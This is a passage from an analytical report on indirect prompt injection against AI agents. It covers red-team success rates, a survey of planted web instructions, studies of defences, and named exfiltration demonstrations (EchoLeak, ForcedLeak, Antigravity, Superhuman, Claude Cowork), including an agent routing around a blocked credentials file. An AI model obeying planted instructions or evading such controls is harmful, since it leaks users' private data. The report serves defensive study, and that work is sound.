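| Coding, first version of Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Practised on the same scenarios with earlier Claude models | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
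| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Practised on the same scenarios for longer, with more varied attacks | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Practised on the same scenarios | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | Developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |

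In coding, the success rate against the same model in the same scenarios rose about sixfold because Gray Swan had improved the attacker. Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the first version of Shade, with a success rate of 2.68%, but against the stronger version its rate was 90.93%, well above Fable 5.1's. A success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and a low one may only mean that the attacker was weak.

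Anthropic considers these conditions deliberately generous to the attacker. A real attacker doesn't usually know exactly how the target has set up an agent, and 200 attempts might attract attention. But attackers can test an attack on their own accounts first, as with ShadowLeak. They still won't know what else is in the target's mailbox or which tools the target has connected.

The coding results are also hard to interpret because Fable 5.1 often wasn't the model that answered. When a classifier detects a request that looks like hacking, Anthropic's software sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the first version of Shade, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger version of Shade, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests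 itself, and none led to a successful attack.

Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable despite those zeros, because the classifier decided which requests reached it and may have sent the ones that most resembled attacks elsewhere. Either way, customers are exposed to whichever model answers, so the combined rate is a better measure of their risk.

Anthropic's products also run filters that inspect what tools return, and some check the agent's actions. With these protections on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in the browser test, but in coding, 12.80% of attempts by the stronger version of Shade succeeded.

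### How a small rate adds up

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Against the first version of Shade, *p* for Claude Opus 5 was 2.68%, or 0.0268. The formula gives these chances of at least one success:

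- With 10 attempts, 1 − 0.9732¹⁰, or about 24%
- With 50 attempts, 1 − 0.9732⁵⁰, or about 74%
- With 200 attempts, 1 − 0.9732²⁰⁰, or about 99.6%

In the actual test, Shade succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios (67.5%) when given 200 attempts at each. The formula gave too high a figure because it assumes the attempts are independent, but some scenarios were much harder than others. Shade's successes, about 214 in total, were all in those 27 scenarios, and it failed all 200 attempts in each of the other 13.

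An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the same pattern. According to VentureBeat, when it controlled a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, 25 would have been enough to reach about 99%.

When targets differ in difficulty, the formula overstates the chance of breaking into any one of them. But repeated attempts do raise the chance of success, as the formula predicts. For Opus 5, the attacker's success rate rose from below 3% per attempt to about two in three with repeated attempts.

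An attacker can also try once on each of many people. Anthropic's example is the same e-mail sent to a thousand inboxes. If agents obey it 0.1% of the time on average, the attacker can expect one success. That expected number is the same even if the attempts aren't independent, but if most of the recipients use the same agent, the successes will probably come in clusters. One e-mail might fail everywhere, while a slightly different one might work on hundreds of people.

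An attack success rate low enough to reassure one user may still be too high for a provider. At a rate of 0.1%, a person who receives one malicious e-mail a year has little to fear, but a company whose agents read a million a year would expect about a thousand successful attacks.

### Planted instructions on the public web

Laboratory tests can't measure how many malicious instructions agents meet in ordinary use, but a study that Khodayari and colleagues published in April 2026 provides some evidence. Most of the pages they studied came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They processed about half of its October 2025 collection, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses on nearly 25 million hosts (roughly, separate websites).

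Their search for telltale phrases produced 31,206 possible matches, including those from the two scanning services. Two reviewers then grouped similar matches, read the surrounding text, opened representative pages in a browser and checked samples of each other's decisions. About half of the matches were harmless, which left the 15,387 planted instructions.

Planted instructions were rare in the Common Crawl pages. They appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million addresses, and on only 285 hosts. Across all the sources, just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, and the most common was simply an instruction for the AI to produce random numbers.

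The 13 instructions meant to obtain confidential information made up less than 0.1% of the total. They were on ten pages, each on a different host. By comparison, 1,521 instructions were meant to improve the reputation of a product, person or source, and about 3,100 were meant to find out whether a visitor was an AI.

Visitors had written few of the instructions. In the Common Crawl pages, only 220 were in comments, forum posts and similar places. The reviewer in Nora's case used this route, which requires no control over the website. An attacker who wants to reach an agent through a trusted site would probably have to use it too.

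Khodayari and colleagues' study provides little evidence about attacks through private channels, because a public archive of web pages doesn't contain people's mailboxes or companies' customer records. The instructions in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak arrived by e-mail, and those in SalesBleed came through an enquiry form. An attacker who wants a particular person's data also has good reason to use e-mail, since that person's agent may never visit a given web page. The rate of attacks could therefore be higher in mailboxes than on the web, but nobody has published a similar count for mailboxes.

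The pages are also more than a year old, and criminals have since shown more interest in the method. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents in this way. Ready-made tools could let people launch attacks without knowing how to write them, and make many attempts with little effort.

### Demonstrations, attempts and confirmed thefts

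News reports about these attacks often mix together evidence of very different strength:

- **A demonstration** proves that a product would have leaked data under certain conditions. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and SalesBleed are demonstrations. Researchers chose the target, wrote the instructions and checked the result themselves.
- **A planted instruction in a live page or real e-mail** proves that someone outside a laboratory wrote one. The 13 instructions from the web study belong here, as do those that Barracuda found in phishing e-mails. They don't prove that any agent read the text, obeyed it or had anything to leak.
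- **A confirmed theft** requires a real victim, private data that reached someone who shouldn't have it, and evidence that an agent sent it because of planted instructions.

There are no confirmed thefts using EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ShadowLeak, the two Rovo leaks or SalesBleed, but that count covers only these six attacks, not every agent in use.

The evidence that these attacks haven't been used against real people varies in quality. Microsoft ran the servers that handled EchoLeak's requests, so it could check whether customers had been affected. Radware had no access to OpenAI's logs, so it was very unlikely to have seen a real attack like ShadowLeak. The lack of public reports of SalesBleed attacks is even weaker evidence, because a company that lost data might not have noticed or might have kept quiet.

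Missing logs make the absence of reported thefts hard to interpret. After a leak like ShadowLeak, the only useful record may be the provider's log of outgoing requests. If the provider has deleted that log, an investigator can't confirm or rule out a theft.

Even victims who know their data was stolen may not know how. A login with a stolen password doesn't show where the thief got it, so the victim might blame a phishing e-mail or a breach at another company and not think to check what an AI assistant had read.

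Companies could make themselves more likely to notice a leak by planting made-up secrets, as laboratory tests do. Security teams already plant fake passwords in real systems and watch for attempts to use them, and they could put one in a mailbox that an agent can read. If someone tried to use it, the company would know that data had escaped, but it would still have to find out whether the agent had sent it.

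## Do instructions to the model and filters on text stop the leak?

A planted fake secret can reveal a leak only after the data has gone. To prevent leaks, developers often begin with defences that work on text, since most of these can be added without changing the model. In Nora's case, the operator could have told the model to ignore instructions on web pages, or the model's developer could have trained it to do so. A classifier could have checked the review before the model read it, and a filter could have checked the address before the harness requested it.

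To stop the leak, a warned or trained model has to recognise that the review isn't part of Nora's request. The classifier has to pick out one harmful review among many harmless ones, and the filter has to recognise that a number in a web address is Nora's budget. An attacker can keep rewriting the review until the defence fails to do this.

### Warnings in the system prompt

In the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, the operator can tell the model to treat web pages, files and e-mails only as information and never to obey instructions in them. Spotlighting marks off passages so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, so that the model reads the real task last. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes similar reminders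 around the content that its assistant Gemini reads.

These measures are easy to add and need no retraining. But a warning is itself more text in the context, and the model must still identify which passages it applies to. Ye and colleagues found that models identify a passage's source largely by how it sounds, which may explain why labels often fail.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences more rigorously than their inventors had, using attackers who could adapt. In one method, a program wrote a planted instruction, saw what the agent did and revised the instruction, repeatedly. As few as 1% of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against spotlighting and sandwiching, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People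 in a public competition found another 265 working attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Repeating the user's task, as sandwiching does, gives little protection when the planted text presents the attacker's task as a necessary part of the user's.

Warnings can also fail after repeated attempts. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three made-up credentials in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off. A second copy of the model then tried to extract them in rounds of ten attempts, writing to the first directly rather than through planted instructions. A rule against revealing credentials failed in round 49, and marking off the user's input failed in round 84. Sandwiching lasted until round 277, when the model disclosed nearly everything. Only one of the first 250 attempts against sandwiching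 had leaked anything, so a short test would have made it look strong.

### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Developers can also train the model itself to resist planted instructions. In a common method, used by the published defence SecAlign, they give the model a request, some data containing a planted instruction, and two possible responses, one that answers the request and one that obeys the planted instruction. They then adjust the model to make the first response more likely and the second less likely.

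Google DeepMind (2025) runs an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini, because finding weaknesses by hand is slow. According to SecurityWeek, the company trained Gemini 2.5 on realistic scenarios containing these attacks, so that the model learned to ignore them and answer the user. Google had reason to keep renewing the attacks, because when attackers could adapt to the defences of the previous version, Gemini 2.0, their success rate rose in 16 of 24 cases.

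Training makes models harder to mislead. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses. The low attack success rates for recent Claude models on Gray Swan's benchmark, measured without Anthropic's specific protections, are also evidence that training helps.

However, a model learns to resist the attacks its developers thought to include. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) notes that training-based defences have the best reported balance of safety and usefulness, but that their protection stays tied to the styles of attack in the training data. In line with this, Nasr and colleagues found that MetaSecAlign, the successor to SecAlign, let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive ones.

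Experience with image-recognition models suggests that searching for new attacks during training works better, according to Nasr and colleagues. Those models became meaningfully robust only when developers did this, and even then only to the kinds of attack included in the search. Google's automated attacker is closer to this approach than a fixed list of attacks would be.

A model may also rely on superficial signs of danger. Willison explains that in Zenity's attack on Cursor, the planted text described the login token without naming it, which made the model less likely to refuse.

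### Classifiers on incoming content

A separate classifier only judges the incoming text, so no other task can interfere with that judgment, and it has no tools for an attacker to misuse. Google trained classifiers for Gemini on attacks it had collected, partly by paying outside researchers to report them. If the classifiers find planted instructions in an e-mail or file, Gemini can leave out the harmful material or decline to answer.

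Often nothing in the text reveals the attack. A request to send the latest figures to the accountants is ordinary from a colleague but could be an attack from a stranger. The e-mail in EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier because its instructions seemed meant for the employee. OpenAI compares spotting these attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary background, and says that classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks. Its example, an e-mail that outside researchers reported in 2025, worked in half of the tests.

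Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four classifiers they tested and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The test favoured the attacker by showing how confident the classifier was about each attempt, which a real attacker usually can't see. Even so, people in the competition found 123 attacks that worked under the strictest setting.

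Making a classifier stricter also makes it block more harmless text. Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 messages a day and one is malicious. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would block about 100 of them a day, and employees would soon want a way to switch it off.

Some defences look for the effect of a planted instruction instead of its wording. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the content and not from the user. Nasr and colleagues' attack still succeeded 76% of the time without using knowledge of MELON, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

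Other filters try to clean the content so that the agent can use the rest. *DataFilter* uses a language model to remove planted instructions, so an attacker can plant instructions for the filter too. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports that attacks the developers wrote by hand against their own filter succeeded less than 1% of the time. A newer filter removes passages that seem irrelevant to the user's question. *MINE* (2026) tested it against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked and planted text on the same topic as the question. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.20% on another.

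Those figures are much better than the ones for older classifiers, but they come from the filters' own developers. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also shown attack success rates near zero in their developers' own tests.

### Output filtering

An output filter checks what the model wrote, regardless of why the model wrote it. It can remove the parts of an answer that would send data out, or look for the private data itself.

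Google's markdown sanitiser for Gemini finds images with outside addresses in an answer and stops the chat window from loading them, so the method used in EchoLeak doesn't work. Checking where an image comes from is much easier than deciding whether an e-mail is dishonest. Google also checks links with Safe Browsing, its service for identifying harmful websites, and replaces suspicious links with a notice.

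This leaves a gap for websites that Google doesn't yet know are harmful. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* describes how a link to a new domain could stay in Gemini's answer and leak data if the user clicked it. The security company reported this to Google on October 5, 2025, and Google closed the report four days later as infeasible to fix. Google could close the gap by removing every outside link, as Amazon did in Amazon Q, but with the same drawback for users.

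Gemini had other checks. *The Trifecta*, by the security company Tenable, reports that links in Gemini's answers passed through a Google address, that suspicious answers were cut short, and that Gemini sometimes refused to respond. Tenable's researchers therefore looked for a way to leak data through Gemini's tools. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that the browsing tool could send a user's saved information and location to an outside server. The image and link filters had no effect on these requests, but Google has since blocked them.

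A sanitiser also protects only the products that use it. SC Media reported that Noma Labs used an attack called GeminiJack to get data out of Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, through an image URL. Google has since dealt with that leak too. A filter also has to act in time, and Copilot's did not in SearchLeak.

Scanning for secrets means using software to compare the model's output with a list of values that must not leave, or with patterns typical of passwords and access keys. In Deep and colleagues' test, a filter blocked any answer containing pieces of the system prompt. It was the only defence that never failed when used alone. They report no leaks in 15,000 attempts, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. Persuading the model doesn't help the attacker here, because the software makes the same comparison whatever instructions the model follows.

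But Deep and colleagues also used text matching to decide whether a leak had happened, so both the filter and the scoring would have missed a credential that the model had reworded or disguised. They acknowledge this limit, but it makes the perfect score much weaker evidence that the filter works. Some of them work for Swept AI, which sells tests of such defences.

Scanning suits credentials because an operator knows exactly which ones to look for, but nobody has a list of everything private in Nora's mailbox. A scanner could protect her budget by blocking every request that contains a number, but then the agent couldn't fetch many ordinary web pages.

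### Silent Egress: leaks that the answer doesn't show

Checking only the final answer misses data that leaves through a tool call. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured how often this happens. They built an agent with a tool for making web requests and put a made-up secret in its context. The user asked for a summary of a web page. The harness automatically fetched the page and added its text to the context, along with details such as the title and description that link previews use.

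Lan and colleagues planted instructions in four parts of the page. The agent reached the page either directly or through a redirect from another address. Half of the instructions told the agent to send the secret in one request, and half told it to spread the secret over several. The researchers ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 480 runs, all on Qwen2.5, a small model with 7 billion parameters.

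The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs (88%). The answer looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks. The agent never contacted that server in 120 further runs with harmless pages, so the planted text must have caused the leaks.

The agent made a request to the attacker's server in 99% of runs when the instructions asked for one request, and in 77% when they asked for several. Splitting the secret across requests made each one harder to recognise as a leak, but the small model often failed to complete the steps. The figures for the runs with several requests need some caution, because Lan and colleagues report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26.3% of those runs but in the first three requests in only 15.8%. By their own definition, the second figure can't be lower than the first.

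They then tested each defence 30 times against the version of the attack with instructions in the main text of the page and a single request. Without a defence, this version always leaked data.

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Marked-off untrusted content | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and marked-off content | 57% | 57% |
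| Allowlist of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text, typical of access keys | 0% | 0% |
| All defences together | 0% | 0% |

The warning helped somewhat, but marking off the content made no difference by itself. Leaks occurred in 20 runs with the warning alone and 17 with both, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

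The last two filters check a request after the model has written it, so they shouldn't affect how often the model tries to send data. Yet the agent tried in only 23% of runs with the word filter, and never with the filter for random-looking text. With the allowlist, which checks requests at the same point, it tried in every run.

Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text while the filter was on. But that would require the model to have information about the filter, and they describe nothing that would have provided it. For the word filter, they suggest that the model sometimes wrote the secret in another form. That would explain why the filter didn't block those requests, but they should then have reached the attacker's server, and none did. Some other difference between the tests, or a mistake in counting attempts, seems more likely. Either way, the zeros aren't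 good evidence that these filters work.

The filter for suspicious addresses did have requests to block, but its list included a word in the test server's address. A real attacker would choose a less obvious address. The allowlist result is easier to trust because the agent tried to send the data in all 30 runs and the software stopped it each time.

The test favoured the attacker because the secret was already in the context, the system prompt contained almost nothing beyond the format for tool calls, and the model was small. The 88% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a current product would leak.

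### The Framing Gap: the same leak in different words

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compared defences against attacks that differed mainly in how they presented the leak. The agent held a made-up token, which its instructions allowed it to send to only one trusted server. Its task was to summarise a web page controlled by the attacker. The tools only recorded what the agent tried to do, and each run consisted of a single decision. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent leaked the token after reading the attacker's page but not after reading a harmless version.

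Rahman and Kim mainly tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced several times. It resisted all 200 attacks that openly asked for the token or used familiar tricks. When they reworded the attacks to present the same leak as a routine part of the task, GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of runs, and in every run with two of the reworded versions. Four of the other five models, all small or old, also leaked far more often after the rewording.

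Five rewordings of one successful attack had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tried three of these at random would have about a 96% chance of at least one success. But none of the thirteen new attacks they wrote worked in 130 runs. A benchmark with only one version of each attack could therefore make the same model look either safe or highly vulnerable.

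The table compares defences against the reworded attacks. In the row for scanning, the attacks also told the model to disguise the token.

| Defence | Model | Leaks without it | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidentiality rule | GPT-4o | 38.1% | 31.9% |
| Confidentiality rule covering any form of disclosure | GPT-4o | 31.9%, with the ordinary rule | 0% |
| Separate channel for untrusted content | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 38.8% |
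| SecAlign | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 32.5% |
| Scan for the exact token | GPT-4o | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Allowlist | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |

Differences of about ten points mean little here, because GPT-4o leaked in 40% of runs one time and 31.9% another with the same set-up. So the ordinary confidentiality rule had no clear effect. SecAlign left about a third of the attacks working, though the table doesn't show that it made the model worse. SecAlign stopped all 20 attempts at a simpler attack of the kind it was designed for, so Rahman and Kim had apparently set it up correctly. But they used it in an agent with tools, whereas its developers trained it for text tasks.

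The protection from the broad confidentiality rule depended on a single phrase. When Rahman and Kim removed that phrase but kept the list of specific forbidden actions, the leak rate rose to 48.8%. An operator can't know in advance which phrase will matter for a new model or a new attack.

The scanner missed disguised tokens, as the table shows. An improved version caught every disguise it was designed for, but one of three new disguises got past it every time. The allowlist and the separation of planner from reader avoided this problem because neither depends on recognising the token.

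Detection worked much better than it had for Nasr and colleagues. Rahman and Kim asked a separate model, GPT-4o mini, whether each page contained instructions to disclose or send a secret. It detected the planted instructions in all 80 tests and flagged no harmless pages. GPT-4o mini is a smaller model from the same family as the one that had followed many of those instructions. A model can evidently detect an attack when that is its only task and still follow it while doing another task.

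However, Rahman and Kim had told the detector what kind of attack to look for, and they did not design their attacks to fool it. They regard its perfect score as an upper limit. Nasr and colleagues' attacker tried to fool the classifiers and usually succeeded.

Rahman and Kim also tried some of the attacks on the ChatGPT product, using their own account and a made-up secret. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 attempts, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. GPT-4o, used directly, had followed some of the same instructions every time. The product may have had a newer model, a different system prompt or additional filters, and the test couldn't show which of these helped. It also checked only whether the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply, with no mailbox or other account connected. Even so, the result is a good reason not to judge a product by tests of the model alone.

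### Is a partial defence worth having?

Security companies often advertise products that catch 95% of attacks. Willison considers that a failing grade, and has said the same of 99%. He disagreed with The Economist's comparison of AI security to Victorian engineering, in which builders allowed for unreliable iron by making structures stronger than necessary. He replied that this approach doesn't suit security because an attacker will search for the 1% that gets through. He thinks the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three conditions for a leak, and the easiest to remove is usually the agent's ability to send data out.

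Google argues that several layers of defence make attacks harder and more expensive, and push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that a company can't solve indirect prompt injection once and move on. Google can quickly block a newly discovered attack by changing a fixed rule. It then generates variations of the attack and uses them to retrain its classifiers and Gemini.

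OpenAI also uses layers but accepts much of Willison's argument. It expects some attacks to get past the model and any filter on incoming text, so it tries to restrict what a misled agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds only up to a limit that the company's software enforces.

How much it helps to layer filters depends on whether they fail independently. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, together they miss 1%. But an attacker can look for text that fools both, and filters often share a weakness. In EchoLeak, Copilot's filters for links and images had the same gap. Nasr and colleagues also found that stacking classifiers didn't solve the problem.

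Deep and colleagues' results are more favourable to combining defences. When they used all their defences together except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something, but none revealed a complete credential in its original form. Each of these defences on its own had failed badly in fewer than 3,000 attempts.

How much a partial defence helps also depends on the attacker. Suppose a criminal sends one e-mail to 100,000 people whose agents would obey it 5% of the time. Without a filter, the criminal could expect 5,000 leaks, and a filter that stopped 99% of them would leave 50. Google is right that such a filter is worth having. But someone who wants one executive's mailbox can test an e-mail on their own account and revise it until it works, as Radware did with ShadowLeak. Willison is right that the filter's average success rate won't protect the executive. Google's two posts don't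 include attack success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much harder its layers have made such an attack.

Even a partial defence may be better than asking the user to approve every action. Claude Code has an auto mode that decides which of the agent's actions to allow, so the user doesn't have to. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default in most plans. In a study Anthropic had commissioned, 1,053 paid testers used the agent and at one point received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it would still have allowed 11% of the commands.

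Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded with three recent Claude models. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and if they were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. A better attacker might also succeed, since the stronger version of Shade still got past Fable 5.1's protections in some coding attempts. Willison wants more independent tests and meanwhile plans to look for practical ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

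## Does limiting where an agent can connect stop the leak?

An agent with no network access can't send data out, but it also can't browse the web for its user. Egress controls are a compromise in which ordinary software lets the agent connect to some destinations and blocks the rest. Most use an allowlist of domains, though some newer ones check each full URL instead.

Suppose the operator of Nora's assistant had limited its page tool to the three installers' websites. The model would still have mistaken the review for part of her request and tried to open the reviewer's web address. But the harness would have compared that address with the list, found no match and returned an error. A more persuasive review would have made no difference, because the model plays no part in the comparison. This is why no data got past the allowlists in the tests by Lan and colleagues and by Rahman and Kim,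 even though the models were easy to mislead.

Allowlists in real products have a worse record. They have usually failed because someone had permitted a destination that an attacker could use.

### Where the software checks a destination

The user's browser, a firewall and the agent's harness can each enforce a limit, and each covers different requests.

| Control | Who enforces it | What it can check | What it doesn't cover |
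|---|---|---|---|
| Content security policy (CSP) | The user's browser | Which servers a web page loads images and other resources from | Requests from the provider's servers, and whatever a permitted server does next |
| Network allowlist | A firewall or similar software around the computer that runs the agent's code | Which servers any program on that computer contacts | Requests from other computers, and usually the full address and the account, because encryption hides them |
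| Check in the fetch tool | The harness | The full address and, in some products, where it appeared earlier | Images in answers, and requests from other tools |

Customers can easily misjudge what a control covers. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service runs companies' agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Companies could already list the servers the sandbox was allowed to contact, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the list did not cover the agent's web search and fetch tools until October 7, 2026. Before then, a company that had listed only its own servers might reasonably have thought its agent could reach nothing else. Now a request for a page on an unlisted server fails, and the search tool leaves out results from those servers.

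The same entry can also have different effects in different lists. In the sandbox's list, an entry for a company's main domain covers only that exact server name unless it includes a wildcard. In the fetch tool's list, the same entry also covers every subdomain, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*. The documentation also warns that letters from other alphabets can make one domain look exactly like another, so an administrator could approve the wrong one without noticing.

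Many legitimate websites have addresses that immediately redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first domain can miss the real destination, as OpenAI points out. Since October 20, 2026, the fetch tool in Managed Agents has also checked addresses reached through redirects against both the company's list and the individual agent's. A network allowlist should also cover domain-name lookups, since a lookup can carry data even if the firewall blocks the connection that follows.

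### An expired domain at Salesforce

ForcedLeak, the attack on Agentforce that began with a public enquiry form, succeeded despite Salesforce's content security policy (CSP). Researchers at Noma Security got the agent to put other potential customers' e-mail addresses into the URL of an image, which the CSP should have stopped the browser from loading.

But the policy still listed a domain whose registration had expired. The entry covered every server under that domain, so the researchers could buy the name and collect the customer data in their own server's logs, as Willison describes. The browser had enforced the policy correctly, but a CSP identifies allowed sites by domain name, so it still allows a domain after the owner changes.

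Noma reported the problem on July 28, 2025, according to Nudge Security. On September 8, Salesforce took back control of the domain and began enforcing Trusted URLs, its list of approved destinations for Agentforce and its Einstein AI products. Noma published its findings on September 25.

Recovering the domain closed this particular gap, and Trusted URLs added an earlier check. A CSP acts only when the browser tries to load something, but the services behind Agentforce would enforce Trusted URLs themselves, according to a Salesforce statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025). Trusted URLs is still a list of domains and would need the same upkeep. SalesBleed later got data past this check through a different flaw, the software's failure to identify an unsafe address.

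Expired domains are easy to find. Registration dates are public, so a company can automatically check every permitted domain and remove those it no longer owns or uses. The remaining cases are harder to catch this way because the permitted domains still belonged to the expected companies.

### A request-logging site on Antigravity's list

Antigravity is Google's code editor with built-in agents. In November 2025, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* described a demonstration in which a developer gave the agent an online guide to connecting a business system. The guide contained instructions in tiny type. The agent collected pieces of the developer's code and cloud account credentials, then used a browser tool to open a web address containing them. A default setting was meant to stop the agent from reading the credentials file, but the agent found another way to read it.

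Antigravity checked the browser tool's destinations against an allowlist, but the default list included a site where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it. Programmers use such sites to test software that sends requests, which is probably why one was on the list. An attacker can use the same normal features to collect data the agent leaks, without having to trick the site or its owner.

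A default list matters more than one a customer writes, because most people never open the list. The other defaults didn't help either, since the recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask the developer for a review. Antigravity also encourages developers to run several agents at once and check on them occasionally, so the developer might not have been watching when the browser tool opened the address.

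Google already knew of the general risk. Antigravity showed new users a warning about data leaks, and Google's page for security researchers listed leaks through the browser agent among the known issues it was working to fix, as Willison noted. PromptArmor therefore published without reporting the problem to Google first. Developers could block this leak by editing the list, which they can open from Antigravity's settings, but that wouldn't have stopped three other leaks PromptArmor had found, which didn't need the browser tool.

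### A form on a permitted domain

In PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, a user asked the AI assistant in Superhuman's e-mail program to summarise the last hour's mail. One unopened message contained planted instructions that made the assistant put the contents of other messages into the address of an image.

Superhuman's CSP blocked images from unknown servers but allowed the Google Docs domain. Google Forms is on the same domain, and it can store data sent in a request and show it to the form's creator. The researchers obtained the full text of several sensitive e-mails from one answer and parts of more than 40 e-mails from another.

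Google owned the domain, as Superhuman's developers would have expected, and did not misuse the data. But the developers needed to know whether strangers could receive data through any service on that domain, which is much harder to determine. The services can also change after someone approves the domain.

Google itself had made the same mistake two years earlier. In *Hacking Google Bard*, Willison described a leak from Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini. Google's CSP permitted images only from its own domains, but outsiders could run small programs on one of them. Google said it had fixed the problem. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, permitted Microsoft servers also forwarded requests to the researchers.

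An allowlist entry can sometimes be narrow enough to separate services that share a domain. Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, accepts an entry for one section of a website, so a developer could allow a company's help pages without allowing its forms. This works only if the website keeps its services in separate sections.

Superhuman responded quickly after PromptArmor reported the leak on the night of Friday, December 5, 2025. On Monday it turned off the vulnerable features, which protected users while developers worked on a proper fix, and on Tuesday it released the first fix. It extended the fixes to other products on December 18 and dealt with further findings on January 11, 2026, the day before PromptArmor published.

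Those other findings show how much a CSP does not cover. Superhuman Mail's assistant could also open any web page to answer a question, so an attacker could use that ability to extract the same e-mails. In Superhuman Go, a separate assistant that can read the user's current web page and connected accounts, the browser loaded images from a server the attacker chose.

### Uploads to someone else's account

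By default, code run by Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, can contact only a short list of domains. One of them hosts Anthropic's API, which developers use to run Claude and store files. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that planted instructions could make the agent upload the user's files to that API using the attacker's access key. Willison explains that the files then arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

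All of the data went to Anthropic, which already processes Cowork users' files. The allowlist specified which company's servers the agent could contact but not whose account it could use there. To close this gap, a control has to also check the account, for instance by refusing any access key except the user's own. A firewall that checks only the server's name can't do that, but Anthropic's interface can, because it reads the key to accept the upload.

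Anthropic had some warning, because Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had described the same way to get data out of Claude's code environment in October 2025. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic responded by treating such leaks as vulnerabilities that researchers should report and urging users to monitor Claude or turn off the access. In March 2026, Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* reported that the file interface could also carry data out of an ordinary Claude chat with no connected services.

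Oasis's attack began with hidden instructions in a link. Anthropic had fixed that flaw by the time Oasis published but was still working on the others, according to VPNCentral's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data*. So the route for sending data out was still a problem about five months after Rehberger's report. A provider can't simply remove its own domain from the allowlist if its product needs that domain to work.

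### OpenAI's index of public addresses

ChatGPT's first check on addresses, from December 2023, had the same weakness as these allowlists. OpenAI did not publish its criteria, but researchers found by experiment that addresses on certain domains passed. Tenable (2025) reported that Bing addresses always passed. Rehberger names two approved domains where he could read a server's logs in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. One belonged to a cloud storage service where anyone can open an account.

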